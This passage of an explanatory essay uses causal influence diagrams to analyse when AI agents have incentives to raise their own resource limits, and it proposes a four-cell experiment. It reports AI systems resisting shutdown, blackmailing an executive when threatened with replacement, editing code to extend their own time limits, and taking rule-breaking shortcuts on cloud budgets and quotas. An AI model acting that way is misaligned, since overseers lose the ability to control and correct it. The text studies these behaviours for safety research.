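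The stated utility may also be incomplete. Suppose an agent acts as if disobeying an instruction to respect its limit lowered its score by w. Raising the cap then scores 0.9 − w, so the agent leaves the cap alone whenever w is above 0.3. A designer who wrote down only C/10 would predict that the agent raises the cap. w may depend on how clearly the prompt states the instruction, so rewording the prompt can change what the agent does even if the cap and the task stay the same.

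More training doesn't always make a model behave more like the agent in the diagram. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the language model OLMo-3 at several points in its training for behaviour such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers. During reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, it rose to 46.1% at around step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. A designer who tested the model only before and after reinforcement learning would have missed the peak. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% after it. Training moves a model towards the optimum for its training reward, which may differ from the utility in a designer's diagram.

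### Whether the arrows match the world

Carey points out that a designer who doesn't know what affects what can't draw the diagram, while one with plenty of experimental data may be able to measure the effects directly. Some situations don't fit a single graph. For example, if an agent can choose between a machine with a token meter and one with only a time limit, the causal relationships depend on which machine it chooses.

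Carey also warns that when another player observes the agent's policy and responds strategically, the two can influence each other in ways that the graph doesn't show. For example, an operator might study how an agent behaved last month before setting this month's cap. The agent's policy then affects its cap, even if nothing the agent does during a run can change the limit for that run.

The agent also has to know about the causal links that the arrows represent. Carey discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent that can do well across a wide enough range of altered environments must have learned their causal structure. Real systems aren't that general. An agent that has only worked under a fixed 6-unit cap may not have learned that the cap can change, or that a higher one would help.

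Software can apply the path rule once the designer has a diagram. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, describe an open-source Python library for this purpose. The designer lists the arrows and says which nodes are decisions and utilities. For the four-node diagram, that takes a few lines:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("D", "L"), ("D", "C"), ("L", "C"), ("C", "U")],
    decisions=["D"],
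    utilities=["U"],
)
```

According to the library's check, this diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on L. If the designer deletes the arrow from D to L, the diagram no longer permits that incentive, but L still passes the check for value of control.

A designer who adds the functions can also use the library to find the best policy and calculate its expected utility under an intervention. In the running example, holding L at 6 while the agent follows its best policy gives an expected utility of 0.5, the same as in the incentive test. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* package also handles diagrams with several agents, so it could model the operator who responds to the agent's policy. The library's checks cannot detect an arrow that the designer forgot to list.

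### What counts as the agent

Two people can agree on every physical fact about a system and still draw diagrams that imply different incentives. One example is the system mentioned earlier, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, describes it as a Q-learner in a two-step environment. In a version with a cap, the predicted rewards would be 0.6 for leaving the cap alone and 0.9 for raising it.

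```
  The whole learner as the agent       The choosing function as the agent

    D ───→ L ───→ C ───→ U               D ───→ L ───→ C
    │             ↑                      │             ↑
    └─────────────┘                      ├─────────────┘

↓

Q
```

The left-hand diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the cap, because a path runs from the decision through the cap to U. In the right-hand diagram, the agent is only the function that picks an action. Its utility is the prediction Q, which the cap doesn't affect, so the path rule excludes the incentive.

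The test for an impact incentive gives the same result for both diagrams. In each, the best policy moves the cap by 4 units compared with a baseline of leaving it alone.

Kenton and colleagues propose testing by experiment whether a system is an agent, which they define as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice ends up in the square it meant to reach 75% of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

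A further experiment tests whether a variable is an end for the agent or only a means. The experimenter stops the variable from affecting anything else, then checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how that variable works. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, so its position is only a means. For a capped agent, the experimenter would stop the cap from limiting the work and check whether the agent still raises it.

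The result depends on how long the system has to adapt. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat behaves as it did before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. For the same reason, they generally count a reinforcement-learning process as an agent but not the frozen policy it produces.

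This helps to choose between the two diagrams of the Q-learner. Suppose an engineer changes the system so that trying to raise the cap lowers it to 2. If the predictions are frozen, the predicted value of trying is still 0.9, so the choosing function still tries. If the learner retrains, it learns that trying leaves only 1 unit for work, worth 0.1, and it stops. The whole learner therefore adapts to how its actions affect the cap, which supports the left-hand diagram. But if the engineer edits the stored predictions instead, the choosing function adapts to those, which supports the right-hand diagram. Carey acknowledges that the answer still depends on which quantities the modeller treats as mechanisms, and leaves this to further research.

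The method's guarantee also assumes that agents optimise expected utility in every situation, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular system is close enough to optimal. A language-model agent's weights are usually fixed while it works, but it can read, so an experimenter can test it without retraining by describing a changed cap in the prompt and seeing whether it changes its plan.

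### A four-cell test

An experiment based on the definitions would vary whether the cap binds and whether the agent can change it. Each agent gets a 10-unit task, with a cap of either 6 units, which binds, or 12, which doesn't. In half the runs with each cap, the agent can spend 1 unit to raise the cap by 4. In the other half, every attempt fails. The experimenter tells the agent which case it is in.

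With a cap of 12, the agent could waste a unit on an attempt and still finish the task, so an optimal agent might or might not make one. To break this tie, the experimenter deducts 0.05 from the score for each attempt.

| Cap | Can the agent change it? | Utility if it leaves the cap alone | Utility if it tries | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.85 | try |
| 6 | no | 0.60 | 0.45 | leave |
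| 12 | yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | leave |
| 12 | no | 1.00 | 0.95 | leave |

Agents with an incentive to get more resources should therefore make attempts mainly in the first row. They could also make some in the second row if they don't believe what the experimenter tells them, since an attempt is worthwhile for an agent that thinks its chance of success is above 37.5%. The experimenter also has to make sure that nothing the agent does can lower the cap of 12, or the agent may have a reason to protect the cap.

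Habit would produce a different pattern, because a model that has learned from other people's code to lengthen any time limit it finds would do so at both caps. A confused agent could try to change the cap in any row, for instance because it misjudges how much work remains or thinks the limit is a bug. Suppose agents tried in 50% of runs in the first row, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Making the cap binding would then add 30 percentage points when the agent can change it and nothing when it can't, and an incentive would explain that 30-point difference.

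The effect of ambiguous instructions is harder to distinguish from that of an incentive. If a user asks for a finished task and mentions a limit, the two requests conflict only when the cap binds. An agent that is unsure which matters more may therefore try to change the cap in the same runs as one that is only trying to finish the task. The experimenter can repeat the first row with a clear statement that the limit takes priority. An agent that was only unsure what the user wanted should then stop trying to change the cap.

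### Evidence from language-model agents

*The AI Scientist* (2024) includes an early report of an agent trying to change its own limit. The system used language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The limit was binding and the system could edit the code, so these cases belong in the first row. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or compare the system's behavior under a longer limit.

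The system's other mistakes make habit or clumsiness a plausible explanation. In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone intervened, and in another it saved so many checkpoints that they took up nearly a terabyte. It also fixed an error caused by the researchers forgetting to create an output folder. A tendency to edit whatever kept a run from finishing would explain both that fix and the change to the time limit.

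*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, mostly from researchers who weren't looking for it. Such anecdotes are less open to the objection that someone staged the result. But people rarely report the runs in which an agent kept to its limit, so the anecdotes can't provide the comparisons that the four-cell test needs.

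#### The shutdown experiments

The best-known experiments on a related question come from Palisade Research, which reported in 2025 that some models interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

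A shutdown isn't quite a resource cap, but here it had a similar effect because it would stop the model before it finished the task. The model could prevent the shutdown, so the experiment also belongs in the first row.

Instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study ran over 100,000 trials and that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The models should have given those instructions more weight than the user's, so the clarity and authority of the instructions don't fully explain the results.

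Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment to find out why models resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, report how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied, over 1,000 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| The shutdown message comes without warning | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
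| The user says that the shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. A model counted as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down, so the failures in the first row include runs where the model just tried to save its work or submit it early.

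Compliance was 7% in the first condition, where the shutdown prevented the model from finishing the task, and 100% in the last, where it didn't. An incentive to finish the task predicts this difference, whereas a habit of interfering with any shutdown would have lowered compliance in both. But moving the shutdown to the end also removed the conflict between the two instructions, so ambiguity predicts the same result.

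The models' written reasoning contained signs of confusion. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply without an advance warning, its reasoning included uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, there were far fewer failures, but the same uncertainty appeared in 89% of them. This confusion could explain most of the failures with a warning, but it didn't appear in the reasoning for about two thirds of those without one.

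Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does. In the comments on their post, one reader objected that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful and still give more weight to an explicit order. Someone replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental reasoning, which is about finishing the present task, from a general kind, which would be a tendency for the model to preserve itself in any situation. They argued that instruction-following and the narrow kind were enough to explain the results.

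An instrumental control incentive on a cap needs only the narrow kind. In the earlier calculation, a clearer instruction raises w, the amount that disobedience takes off the agent's score. When w was low, finishing the problems added more to the score than disobedience took off. So the ambiguity explanation is partly about which objective the model had, and the incentive follows from that objective. The explanation is compatible with models having had a reason to interfere when the instruction was unclear, and it suggests that a designer can often remove that reason by saying plainly that a limit comes first.

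It is uncertain how far this extends. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that their clarified prompts worked better than Palisade's in the same environment, but they don't claim their wording would work elsewhere. Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, and notes that most of the problem that remained after clarification came from a single model.

Another experiment shows why a test should include runs in which the agent has nothing to gain. According to *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic found that leading models threatened with decommissioning blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs. A comment on the DeepMind post quotes the study's further finding that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same aims, which an unfinished task can't explain. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire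 for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

#### Budgets and quotas

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents the benchmark that most closely matches the four-cell test. It gives agents seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules. Several involve resource limits. In one, a team's cloud budget is running short, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job that needs graphics processors, using either its assigned quota or an account with a higher one.

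Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%) across ten models. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, equivalent to 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Blocking the procedure is like making a cap bind, in that the agent can't succeed within the rules. We would therefore expect the increase if agents had an incentive to take the shortcut. The increase is much smaller than the effect in the shutdown experiments, perhaps because the rules were clearer and the situations more ordinary. Most agents accepted failure instead of taking the shortcut, which we wouldn't expect from a diagram with task success as the only utility.

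The benchmark also includes two conditions that a test of caps could copy. The rules permit the shortcut in both, but it is useful in only one, so any difference in behavior between them can't be due to permission. But neither the benchmark's eight conditions nor the shutdown studies vary whether the shortcut is available, so none of the experiments described here fills all four cells.

A designer could adapt the quota task to do so. Half the agents would get a quota that already covers the job, and half of each group would find the other account closed. Suppose agents took the shortcut in 20% of runs when the quota was too small and the other account was open, and in 5% of runs in the other three cells. With 210 independent runs per cell, the difference would be 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. That would be enough to detect the effect on average. If two models again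 produced most of the cases, though, the designer would need more runs of each model to find out which agents had the incentive.
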